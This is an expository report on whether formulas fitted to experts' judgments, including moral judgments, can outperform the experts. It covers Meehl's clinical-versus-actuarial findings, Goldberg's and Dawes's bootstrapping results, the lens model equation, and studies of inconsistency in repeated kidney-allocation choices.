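# Models fitted to expert moral judgments, and what they lose

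## Expert judgment, statistical formulas and models of the expert

A model fitted to expert moral judgments is a formula or neural network that predicts what a group of experts would say about a moral question. Its developers adjust it until its answers come close to the experts' on cases the experts have already judged. The approach grew out of psychology, where researchers since the 1920s have compared the forecasts of psychiatrists, counselors and parole officials with those of simple formulas. The formulas have usually done as well or better. It is unclear how much of this result carries over to ethics, because the forecasts were about events that later did or did not happen, and whether an act was right is not such an event.

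### One patient and three ways to decide

Suppose a 71-year-old woman with diabetes has gangrene in her left foot. Her surgeons expect her to die within weeks if they do not amputate, and to live for several years if they do. She refuses the operation. On most days she can explain what refusing means, but on some days she insists the foot is healing. Her daughter wants the surgeons to go ahead. The surgeons ask the hospital's ethics consultant whether they may operate against the patient's refusal.

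The consultant can decide as she usually does, by reading the file, sitting with the patient and thinking it over. Alternatively, the hospital could collect several hundred earlier cases of refused surgery, record the outcome of each, and have a statistician work out which features went with good outcomes. A formula fitted to outcomes is called an outcome model. The hospital could instead fit a formula to the consultant's own past answers, which would be a model of the judge. For this, the statistician needs only the features of each file and the consultant's answer, not how the patient fared.

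Ethics can seldom use an outcome model, mainly because records of what happened do not establish whether an act was permissible. A hospital can find out whether a patient survived, whether she sued, and whether she said a year later that she was glad of the operation, but none of these facts answers the surgeons' question of whether they *may* operate. A patient can live for ten years after an operation that nobody had the right to perform. Treating later gratitude as decisive is itself a moral position, which a defender of the right to refuse treatment would reject. Patients who died after their surgeons respected a refusal also cannot be asked for their view. Outcome models are still useful in this case, since the estimate that she will die within weeks may well come from one and gives the consultant another fact to weigh.

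This report uses three terms from research on judgment. The *verdict* is the answer, "permissible" or "not permissible", without the reasons for it. A *cue* is any recorded feature of the case that a person or a formula can use, such as the patient's age, her chance of survival, her daughter's wish, or the doctors' finding on her capacity to understand and weigh the decision. The *criterion* is the independent fact against which researchers score a judgment. The criterion for the surgeons' forecast is whether the patient is alive in three months, but the consultant's verdict ordinarily has no criterion.

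Suppose the consultant reads this file in March, forgets it, and reads it again in October, saying no the first time and yes the second, though nothing about the patient has changed. The difference is *noise*, variation that nothing morally relevant explains. Noise also arises between people, as when the answer depends on which of two consultants is on duty. *Bias* is error in a consistent direction. If every consultant had learned to treat the refusal of a life-saving operation as a sign of confusion, they would agree with one another but all permit too many operations. Averaging ten of their verdicts would reduce the noise but not this *shared bias*, and a formula fitted to their verdicts would reproduce the bias.

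*Consistency* can mean giving the same verdict when the same file comes back, or giving the same verdict to files that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the patient's name or the order in which the notes list the facts. A formula with fixed weights always gives the same verdict on an identical file, but it may still treat two patients differently because of their postcodes if postcode is among its cues. Verdicts can be consistent in both senses and still be wrong, as when a consultant permits every operation, including those that should be refused.

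### From parole scores to Meehl's book

The earliest known comparison of a formula with experts concerned parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men whom Illinois had released on parole, 1,000 from each of three prisons. He sorted them by 21 factors, including type of offense, age and previous record. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reports that a man received one point for each factor on which his category had a lower violation rate than parolees as a whole. Burgess added up the points, giving every factor the same weight. His published table covers 1,000 men.

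| Favorable factors, out of 21 | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Prison psychiatrists had also predicted which men would succeed on parole. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives figures for two of them. They were right 85% and 80% of the time when they called a man unlikely to violate parole, and 30% and 51% of the time when they called him likely to. A rule that predicted success for anyone with ten or more favorable factors was right 86% of the time when it predicted success and 51% of the time when it predicted failure. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal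 (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, give a slightly different account, in which three psychiatrists were slightly better than the score at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They add that the psychiatrists left a sizable share of the men undecided, whereas the score covered everyone.

It was a modest victory. Burgess chose his favorable categories from the same records he then used to test the score, although Grove and Meehl consider the resulting advantage negligible because there were so many cases and he did not tune the weights. More important, the ten-factor rule was barely more accurate than predicting success for everyone. Of the 1,000 men in the table, 715 kept their parole, so that prediction would have been right 715 times, while the rule was right 722 times. Schuessler reports a later check of 22 such parole tables, which on average removed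 only 16% of the errors made by predicting the same outcome for everyone. The score sorted men well into better and worse risks, but most fell in the middle, where outcomes were hard to predict.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, turned scattered studies of this kind into a general claim. His book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) distinguished two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information informally. In statistical or "actuarial" prediction, a fixed rule based on past frequencies combines it, as in life insurance. About 20 comparisons of the two methods existed by then, and Grove and Meehl say that the statistical method equaled or beat the clinicians in every one.

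Some of those comparisons gave the experts an advantage. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counselors with an equation that predicted freshman grades from an aptitude score and the high school record. The counselors had both numbers, plus further tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and habits, and an interview. Their predictions were roughly as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men. A 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia used a 30-item scale to predict how patients would respond. The items were often impressionistic, and the scale's author had set their weights by judgment from earlier research. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve. The psychiatric staff correctly identified 52% and 49%, respectively.

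Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl restated the case for a general scientific readership in *Science* in 1989. Their 1993 chapter, "Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction", opens with another parole example, from Pennsylvania. Interviewers there had rated each prisoner's prospects, and the parole board followed their recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. Within a year, about a quarter of the parolees had failed. The interviewers' ratings had almost no *validity* (how closely judgments track the criterion). Their highest correlation with any of the outcomes was .06. A formula using the offense type, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules reached .22. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that this is also weak, but the interviewers had all three facts available to them.

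### What the meta-analyses found

Two large reviews have since pooled the evidence. William Grove and four colleagues published one in 2000, and Grove and Meehl had given its main results four years earlier. It covers 136 studies containing 617 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business bankruptcy. Grove counted a study as favoring one side only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, for example 60% correct against 50%. On that basis, 64 studies favored the formula, 64 were about even and 8 favored the clinician. Recht, working from the 2000 publication, gives nearly the same split (46%, 48% and under 6%), though he puts the required difference at about five percentage points.

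Grove had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better than formulas, but the eight studies in which they did had nothing obvious in common. Neither years of experience nor professional training made any real difference to how the experts fared against the formulas. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula used, and in none did they have less.

Meehl was hardly a neutral reader of this record, so a second review by other people is valuable. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed predictions by mental health practitioners. In their most strictly selected set of 48 comparisons, 52% favored the statistical method, 38% showed comparable accuracy and 10% favored the clinician. The two reviews probably share some studies, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Still, in both reviews formulas rarely did worse than experts, but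 in roughly four or five comparisons out of ten they did not clearly do better, which is a milder result than the finding's reputation suggests.

### Meehl's conditions

Meehl thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions, and Recht sets out the restrictions he placed on comparing them with formulas. The question must have a small number of possible answers, as when asking whether a prisoner will reoffend if released. The clinician and the formula must work from the same data, in a form that a mechanical rule can process, and they are judged on their average performance over many cases. Dawes and colleagues add that researchers must make sure a formula has not simply picked up accidents of the sample they built it on, for instance by testing it on fresh cases.

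Researchers have often broken the rule about equal data, nearly always by giving the clinician more information. The result is still clear when the formula wins, but a clinician's win may be due to the extra information. Dawes and colleagues interpret the medical exceptions this way. In one, an intensive care specialist predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, but the specialist had examined the patients and taken their histories. A later version, APACHE-III, was better than such judgments at predicting who would leave the hospital alive.

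An expert can also still contribute when the formula has the same data. Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, then usually fatal, asked pathologists to rate biopsy slides on nine features and to judge overall severity. Their overall judgments bore almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their nine ratings predicted survival modestly. The pathologists could see what mattered in a slide but were poor at combining it. In the amputation case, likewise, somebody has to talk to the patient before "capacity: fluctuating" can appear in the file, and nothing in the meta-analyses bears on the skill this takes.

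### Why scoring by averages favors the formula

Recht argues that under these conditions the statistical side wins "almost by definition". His derivation is short. Let $y_i$ be what happens to person $i$, with 1 for a parole violation and 0 for none, and let $x_i$ be the recorded data on that person. A forecaster states a probability $p_i$. One common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the event, averaged over all $N$ people; lower is better:

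$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Now sort the people into groups with identical data. The forecaster has only the data to go on, so everyone in a group must receive the same forecast $p$. If a share $q$ of the group goes on to violate parole, the group's average score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast. The first is zero when $p = q$ and grows as the two move apart. So the best forecast for each person is their group's violation rate, which is what an actuarial table contains. Recht shows that under any scoring function, not just the Brier score, the best forecast depends only on the group's rate and the function itself.

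Burgess's table can illustrate this if the number of favorable factors is the only information. Forecasting the overall violation rate of 28.5% for all 1,000 men yields a Brier score of 0.204. Forecasting each group's own rate yields 0.158, the lowest score possible for forecasts based only on the number of favorable factors. Of the 85 men with five or six favorable factors, 57 violated parole. A 67% forecast of violation for each of them has an average Brier score of 0.22, while a psychiatrist who forecast 90% would score 0.27.

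Recht argues that once people agree on how to score decisions, the best way of deciding is already fixed, which he calls "metrical determinism." Meehl knew he was relying on this. He granted that a clinician may notice a rare and decisive fact that no table contains, but replied that one can still count how often such hunches come true. He concluded his book, "Always the actuary will have the final word." Recht objects that agreeing to count is what decided the contest. A physician or trial judge may look after things the score leaves out, and the person whose case it is cares about that case, not the average.

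### What is left of the empirical finding

The derivation proves less than "almost by definition" suggests, because it applies only to the best conceivable rule, built by someone who already knows the rates. Real formulas use rates from earlier cases, which can go out of date. Schuessler describes how Illinois drew up a new parole table in 1938, and how a check on 1,108 men paroled in the next two years found violation rates averaging about 13 percentage points below the forecasts. Men at every score had become better risks. The winning formulas were also far from the best conceivable. Burgess counted factors without weighting them, and the weights on the electroshock scale came from someone's reading of the literature, so no theorem guarantees that such tallies will beat a psychiatrist.

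The theorem also assumes that people with the same recorded data receive the same forecast, but most of the clinicians in these studies were under no such constraint. Sarbin's counselors had met the students. If the counselors had learned something useful from the interviews that was missing from the two test results, they could have beaten the equation without contradicting the theorem, but they did not beat it. Recht's argument therefore does not refute the part of Meehl's finding that is about people, which is that experts with more information than a crude formula have seldom used the extra information to make more accurate forecasts. The argument does undercut any inference from this finding to the claim that formulas make better *decisions*, since that depends on whether the score captures everything the decision was meant to achieve.

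The amputation case raises an earlier problem, because the derivation needs a value of $y$ for each past patient, a fact that settles whether operating was permissible, and the hospital doesn't record one. It could use the consultant's verdict instead. The derivation would still work, with $q$ now the share of similar files on which she said "permissible", but the best forecast would be a forecast of her verdict. She would then be right by definition, and no formula could outscore her. Psychologists who fitted formulas to a judge's verdicts avoided this circularity by scoring both the judge and the formula against a separate criterion, on which the formula was often more accurate.

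## Why a model of a judge can be more accurate than the judge

One of the earliest models of a judge came from a 1917 study of farm experts, who used to rate ears of corn in spring to predict the size of the crop. A researcher named Hughes had experts rate 500 ears and fitted a formula to a typical expert's ratings. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, reports that the formula's scores came close to the experts' ratings but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear. A formula can therefore imitate a judge well and still forecast badly. But when psychologists returned to the method in the 1960s, they found that such formulas often forecast slightly better than the judges they imitated.

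### Fitting a formula to a judge

Suppose the hospital in the amputation case wants a model of its ethics consultant. The work has four steps.

1. Code the cues. Someone turns every file into numbers, such as the patient's age in years, her chance of surviving without surgery, and her capacity to decide on a scale from 0 to 4.
2. Collect verdicts. The consultant reads the files and rates each one, say from 0 (operating is clearly impermissible) to 10 (clearly permissible).
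3. Regress the verdicts on the cues. A computer finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to her ratings, which means minimizing the sum of the squared differences.
4. Use the formula in her place. For a new file, the hospital enters the cues and takes the formula's score where it would have taken her rating.

With $k$ cues $X_1$ to $X_k$, the formula is

$$\hat{Y}_s = b_0 + b_1X_1 + \dots + b_kX_k$$

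where $\hat{Y}_s$ is the predicted rating and the $b$'s are the fitted weights. No outcome data enter at any step. An outcome model needs the same arithmetic, with recorded outcomes in place of the consultant's ratings.

Armstrong warns that regression can seldom handle more than about five cues. He says twenty cases may be enough if the researcher invents them so that the cues vary independently, but more than a hundred are needed if the cases are real, because their cues tend to vary together. He also recommends asking several experts what information they use, since people don't always know what affects their own judgments. For example, an interviewer may believe she is assessing job skills when a candidate's height or accent is affecting her rating.

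*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) gives the usual explanation of why such a formula might be more accurate than the judge it was fitted to. Boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction make a clinician's ratings noisy. This noise can only lower their accuracy, and the formula is free of it. But the formula also leaves out anything useful that the clinician does with the cues beyond weighting and adding them. The model is more accurate than the clinician only if removing the noise helps more than this omission hurts.

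### The lens model equation

The comparison rests on an idea of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A judge cannot observe the criterion directly and has to infer it from cues, much as one sees an object through a lens. The criterion and the judgment are both related to the same cues, so a researcher can fit one formula to each. Kenneth Hammond and two colleagues worked out the statistics in 1964, and Tucker gave their equation its usual form in the same year:

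$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is the judge's validity, the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
- $R_e$ is the correlation between the criterion and the best linear formula for predicting it from the cues. It measures how predictable the facts are.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judgments and the linear formula fitted to them. It measures how predictable the judge is.
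- $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the judge weights the cues much as the facts require.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge gets something right that no weighted sum of the recorded cues captures, such as a combination of symptoms that matters only when they occur together.

Researchers often call $R_s$ "consistency", but a judge who always gives the same verdict on the same file can still have an $R_s$ below 1. For example, a consultant might refuse every operation on a patient who understands her situation and objects, whatever the other cues, and weigh the cues only for patients who do not understand. Her $R_s$ could be below 1 because this rule is not a weighted sum. A low $R_s$ can come from noise, from a more complicated rule, or from both.

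The equation follows in a few lines. Put the criterion $Y_e$ and the judgments $Y_s$ on scales with mean 0 and variance 1, and split each into its formula's prediction and a remainder:

$$Y_e = \hat{Y}_e + u_e, \qquad Y_s = \hat{Y}_s + u_s$$

The standard deviations are $R_e$ and $R_s$ for the predictions, and $\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$ for the remainders. Least-squares remainders are uncorrelated with every cue, and so with both predictions, which are weighted sums of the cues. The correlation between $Y_e$ and $Y_s$ is therefore the covariance of the two predictions plus the covariance of the two remainders. Writing each covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives the lens model equation.

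To find the model's validity $r_m$, replace the judgments $Y_s$ with the predictions $\hat{Y}_s$. The remainder $u_s$ disappears, and the covariance with the criterion is $G R_e R_s$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the predictions turns this into a correlation:

$$r_m = \frac{G\,R_e\,R_s}{R_s} = G\,R_e$$

Subtracting the judge's validity gives the model's advantage:

$$r_m - r_a = G\,R_e\,(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

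The model is more accurate than the judge when the gain, $G R_e(1-R_s)$, exceeds the loss, which is the term containing $C$. If the judge is perfectly predictable, both are zero and the model and the judge are equally accurate. If the cues predict the criterion perfectly, there is no loss, and the model is more accurate than any judge who has positive validity but is not perfectly predictable.

The gain can also be negative. A judge who weights the cues in the wrong direction has a negative $G$, and applying those weights more consistently makes the forecasts worse. For example, Armstrong argues that journal peer reviewers are biased against surprising findings, so authors with new results should hope for unreliable reviewers, who will sometimes let a good paper through.

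Researchers now use the same framework to study language models. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares the direction and size of the weights that organizations and large language models give to the same cues.

### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

Goldberg tested the argument on data that Meehl had collected. The 861 patients, from seven hospitals and clinics, had each received a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. They had also filled in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the scores and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg then fitted one formula to each psychologist's ratings and compared its validity with the psychologist's.

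The task was a hard test for a weighted sum. Meehl had chosen it because clinicians believed that the pattern of scores distinguished psychosis from neurosis. The psychologists and the formulas had the same information, so a psychologist could outperform a formula only by combining the scores better.

For the typical psychologist, $G$ was .68, $R_e$ was .46, $R_s$ was .77 and $C$ was .08. The model's validity was .68 × .46, or .31, compared with .28 for the psychologist. Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings for each patient and analyzed the averages as if they came from one judge.

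| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ | .68 | .72 |
| $R_e$ | .46 | .46 |
| $R_s$ | .77 | .89 |
| $C$ | .08 | .13 |
| Gain, $G R_e(1-R_s)$ | .072 | .036 |
| Loss, $C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$ | .045 | .053 |
| Validity of the judge | .28 | .35 |
| Validity of the model | .31 | .33 |

Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they modeled. The differences were small, from .01 in the psychologist's favor to .07 in the model's. When Goldberg fitted the models to a seventh of the cases, about 123 patients, and tested them on the rest, 79% were still more accurate than their psychologists. When he used a tenth of the cases, 72% were.

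In one of the seven groups of patients, the typical psychologist was clearly more accurate than the model, which is not visible in the average result for all 861 patients. In this group of 181, the psychologist reached .20 and the model only .13. $G$ was low, at .24, and $C$ was .19, so about half of the psychologists' accuracy came from patterns the weighted sum could not represent.

An outcome model, fitted to the diagnoses themselves, did much better than either, reaching .46. A simple index that adds three of the scores and subtracts two others reached .44, and the best single psychologist reached .39. Goldberg therefore proposed modeling the judge only where no usable outcome records exist. He used a task with known diagnoses to check the method.

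### Why averaging leaves little for the model to do

The model of the 29 psychologists' average rating was slightly *less* accurate than the average itself. Averaging tends to cancel each psychologist's random errors against those of the other 28. $R_s$ rose from .77 to .89, so removing irregularities could improve accuracy only half as much. $C$ also rose, from .08 to .13. If several psychologists recognize the same informative pattern of scores, averaging preserves its effect on their ratings while reducing the noise. The weighted sum discards that pattern, which now lowers accuracy more than removing the irregularities raises it.

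A neural network can represent combinations of cues, so it would not have to discard them. But it needs many more cases, and with too few it will also learn the judges' noise.

In Goldberg's data, averaging improved accuracy more than modeling did. The averaged ratings had a validity of .35, compared with .31 for the typical model. But averaging requires every expert to judge every case, so where experts' time is scarce, Goldberg suggested fitting a formula to the averaged ratings and using it from then on. The formula's validity was .33, still well above the typical psychologist's .28.

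The best individual model did better still, at .43, but Goldberg found no reliable way to identify the best psychologist without the diagnoses. Psychologists whose ratings were easy to predict were no more accurate than the others. Those who agreed closely with the group average had models about as good as the average, while those who disagreed with it had models that were much better or much worse. A hospital that chooses the most predictable consultant, or the one who agrees most with her colleagues, therefore cannot be sure it has chosen the most accurate one.

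Armstrong describes a case in which neither averaging nor modeling would have removed the judges' shared bias. Fifteen psychiatrists predicted which of 40 newly admitted mental patients would become violent. They tended to predict violence from patients who seemed suspicious (a correlation of .49), but suspiciousness was almost unrelated to actual assaults (−.03). A model fitted to their predictions would consistently rate suspicious patients as dangerous.

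### How much the judge's own weights matter

In 1971, Dawes explained the success of these models much as Goldberg did. He wrote that a formula extracts the valid principles a judge follows and applies them without the headaches and boredom that interfere with the judge's use of them. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he took back this explanation, writing "I was wrong." He had begun to wonder whether an expert's weights were any better than arbitrary ones.

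Dawes had an assistant give each cue the sign that common knowledge suggested, so that a higher paranoia score, for example, pointed toward psychosis. The assistant then drew the size of every weight at random and repeated the procedure 10,000 times for each data set. Dawes also tried equal weights, after putting the cues on a common scale. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) gives the average validities for five tasks.

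| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Outcome model, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judges at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judges at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
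| Laboratory task with ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

In Goldberg's data, replacing the psychologists' judgments with a model of them raised validity by .03. Random weights with the right signs raised it by .02, so about two-thirds of the improvement didn't depend on how much weight the psychologists gave each score. Equal weights raised it by .06, twice as much as the model of the psychologists.

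Dawes wrote in 1972 that random weights outperformed the models of the judges in all his examples, but his figures show this for only three of the five tasks, two of which used the same students. The models of the judges did better than random weights in Goldberg's data and the ellipse task, so the experts' weights sometimes carry information. Equal weights beat the models of the judges in all five tasks.

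Weighted sums of the same cues tend to correlate highly even when their weights differ a good deal. Take two uncorrelated cues $X$ and $Y$, each with variance 1. The formulas $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ each give double weight to a different cue. Their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4 and each has a variance of 5, so they correlate at 4/5, or .80. If the two cues themselves correlate at .50, as test scores and school grades might, the formulas correlate at .93. Decision researchers use the term "flat maximum" to mean that accuracy changes little as the weights change near their best values, although reversing the sign of a weight reduces accuracy far more.

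In three of the tasks, equal weights even beat the formulas fitted to outcomes. Those formulas estimated their weights from few cases, and Dawes recommends at least 15 or 20 cases per cue before trusting fitted weights over equal ones. The study of graduate students' grades had 90 students and 10 cues, or nine students per cue.

This leaves the expert to choose the cues and say which way each one points. Dawes thinks this is where expertise lies, and cites Einhorn's pathologists as an example. His argument requires each cue to point the same way whatever the values of the others, but the true rule need not be a sum. In the ellipse task, the experimenters computed the right answer by multiplying pairs of features, and a simple sum still reached .97. Where a cue changes direction, someone has to recode it. Armstrong's example is hiring new PhDs. He thinks having no publications is a bad sign,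 having a few is good, and having a great many makes evaluators suspect their quality. He suggests replacing the count with two yes-or-no cues.

Dawes also describes how equal weights were used in a dispute over values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to adopt a hollow-point bullet, which they expected to stop an attacker more reliably. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected to the injuries it would cause. Hammond and a colleague, Leonard Adelman, asked the policymakers what mattered to them, and they named stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on all three. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one the police were using, and the city council accepted it.

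The ratings for serious injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weighting, which counted them separately, gave harm about twice the weight of stopping power. If the policymakers had listed harm as one consideration, equal weights might have selected a different bullet. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were worth considering, since every other one was inferior to some alternative. The others could be eliminated using the ratings alone, but the choice among the eight depended on how harm was weighted against stopping power.

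If many sets of weights predict a judge's ratings about equally well, a close match with those ratings is weak evidence about how the judge arrived at them. Dawes called linear models "lousy models of human judgment" for this reason.

### The size of the gain across studies

Later reviews confirm that models of judges usually do better than the judges, but only modestly. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined the lens model with data from earlier studies. He concluded that modeling will improve judgments "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". He added that one could apply it blindly where information about the criterion is missing or vague, which assumes that a criterion exists. Armstrong later counted 11 published comparisons of forecasts. The models were more accurate in eight, less accurate in one and tied in two.

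*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covered 259 tasks from 78 papers. The average validity was .55 for the judges and .64 for their models. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, often with two or three cues and students as judges. In the 27 tasks with experts, the models' advantage was only .01, compared with .11 for novices. The experts' $C$ averaged .17, against .03 for the novices, which suggests that experts more often use something the formula misses. The models' advantage was also smaller when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves (.05) than when the researchers gave them the cues as numbers (.10). An ethics consultant who has to sit with a patient to assess her capacity is in the first situation, where the models' advantage was smaller.

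Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, concentrated on tasks closer to real decisions and excluded studies that gave the judges feedback. Across their 35 studies, the models were more accurate than the judges in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain in validity of .07 (95% confidence interval .01 to .13). The gain was .03 for experts and .12 for novices. In a second analysis, which used 44 of the tasks and corrected for measurement error and other distortions, the overall gain was .23, and experts gained more than novices (.22 versus .17). It is therefore unclear whether experts or novices benefit more from modeling. Only one study had both groups judge the same tasks, which were weather forecasts, and modeling made no difference to accuracy there.

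Kaufmann and Wittmann also grouped the tasks by type of criterion. The gain was .08 in the 33 tasks with an objective criterion, such as bankruptcy or months of survival, and .07 in the 15 that used test scores. In the four tasks where the criterion was someone's judgment, the gain was .03, with an interval from −.19 to .25.

These four tasks are the closest in the literature to moral judgment. Models of 13 physicians rating the severity of heart failure, scored against a single physician's opinion, gained .08. Models of 40 general practitioners deciding when to prescribe antidepressants, scored against an expert on the treatment guidelines, lost .05. The models of one university admissions committee, scored against later faculty ratings, gained .06. Models of 22 students guessing which of two bags a series of poker chips had come from gained .15. Weighting by the number of judges reproduces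 the average of .03. Without the poker chips, the average for the three professional tasks is about −.02. Four tasks are too few to show that modeling fails against a criterion of this kind, but they give no reason to expect the gain seen with objective outcomes.

How the cues are coded can also reverse a result. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%, which Dawes described as the only published exception he knew of to the pattern of models beating their judges. Goldberg noted that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, so he rescaled them and refitted the models. After that, 72% of the models did better than their loan officers. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, was right 80% of the time.

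### Four ways for an imitator to beat people

The same question has come up about artificial intelligence, since language models learn largely by predicting what people would write. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), Tom Cunningham of the Integrity Institute asks whether human performance is therefore an upper limit on theirs, and distinguishes four senses in which an AI could beat people. Let $a$ be the correct answer to a question and $\hat{a}_i$ the answer of person $i$ out of $m$ people. The error is the squared distance from the correct answer, and $E$ is the average over questions. The AI beats people in each sense if its average error is no larger than the quantity shown.

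| Sense | The AI has to match | Error to match |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average person | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i E[(a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$ |
| Medium | the average of everyone's answers | $E[(a-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i\hat{a}_i)^2]$ |
| Strong | the best single person | $\min_i E[(a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$ |
| Super-strong | whoever is best on each question | $E[\min_i (a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$ |

A model can easily be more accurate than the judges in the weak sense of having a smaller error than they have on average. On any question, the average of the judges' squared errors equals the squared error of their average answer plus the variance of their answers. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and three judges say 12, 14 and 16. Their squared errors are 4, 16 and 36, which average 18.7. Their average answer is 14, which has a squared error of 16, and the variance is the other 2.7. So a model that always gives the average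 answer will have a lower squared error than the judges' average whenever they disagree. In this example the model is still 4 too high, because all three judges were too high, and the judge who said 12 is closer.

Goldberg's formula was more accurate than his psychologists only in the weak sense, though he measured correlations rather than squared errors. The formula was fitted to their averaged ratings and reached a correlation of .33. That was better than the typical psychologist (.28) but worse than the averaged ratings (.35) and the best psychologist (.39).

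Cunningham is more optimistic about the medium and strong senses, because an AI can combine specialists' knowledge. If pediatric radiologists label the children's scans and other specialists label the rest, a model trained on all the labels could be better overall than any one of them. This works only if people mostly answer questions they know about. If every radiologist labeled every scan, the model would learn something like the average opinion and do worse than the specialists on their own cases.

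To beat the best person on every question, an AI might combine facts that no single person has put together. It might find a regularity in people's reports that they have missed, as it might find a cycle in a long record of astronomical observations. It might also learn what people can recognize but not describe, and use that knowledge to search for better answers. Cunningham derives these possibilities from a simple mathematical model in which the world determines the correct answer to every question.

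For some questions, people's judgments define the correct answer. Cunningham's example is content moderation, where a company may count a post as a violation if most of its paid raters say so. A model can then be more accurate than an individual rater if it predicts the majority's decision more reliably than that rater's vote does, but it cannot be more accurate than the majority.

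## How much moral judgments vary from one occasion and one expert to the next

A fitted formula improves on the consultant's judgments mainly by removing noise, so its possible gain depends on how noisy those judgments are. Her $R_s$ also reflects things other than noise, so a more direct way to measure the noise is to give her the same case again, presented so that she is unlikely to recognize it, and count how often her answer changes.

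### Choosing between the same two patients up to ten times

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this with choices about kidney transplants. Participants read about two hypothetical patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient:

- number of dependent children
- years of life the transplant would add
- years on the waiting list
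- hours of work a week expected after the transplant
- alcoholic drinks a day before the diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- obesity level
- chance of rejecting the kidney

Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, so someone who finished all five sessions answered each of the six ten times. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients to disguise the repeats. Sessions were about two days apart on average. The results come from the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

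The repeated comparisons differed in difficulty. In one of the two easy ones, one patient would gain 15 years of life and the other 10, but the first did worse on all seven other features. A harder one compared an obese patient who had no children and no criminal record with a patient of normal weight who had three children, had committed two serious crimes and had one drink a day. In the two with the most trade-offs, four features favored each patient.

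Keswani and colleagues counted how often each person's answers to a repeated comparison differed from the answer that person gave most often. On average, 6–20% of answers differed, with the fewest differences in the easy comparisons. Answers also changed more when the person's own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, when the person used many features, and, to a lesser extent, when the person took longer to answer.

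These percentages understate the instability because researchers must estimate a person's usual answer from the same few responses. Someone who answered a question ten times by tossing a coin would, on average, depart from their more frequent answer only 38% of the time, not 50%.

An earlier, smaller study with nearly the same design, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), ran up to ten sessions over two weeks and analyzed two groups, of 19 and 52 people. In the larger group, people gave their usual answer 86–88% of the time on comparisons that divided the participants, and over 99% of the time on those where nearly everyone agreed. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to a repeated comparison.

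Carelessness seems to explain little of this. Participants in the larger group had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. They also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual one, which suggests they were undecided. On one comparison, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average and the others took 9.1.

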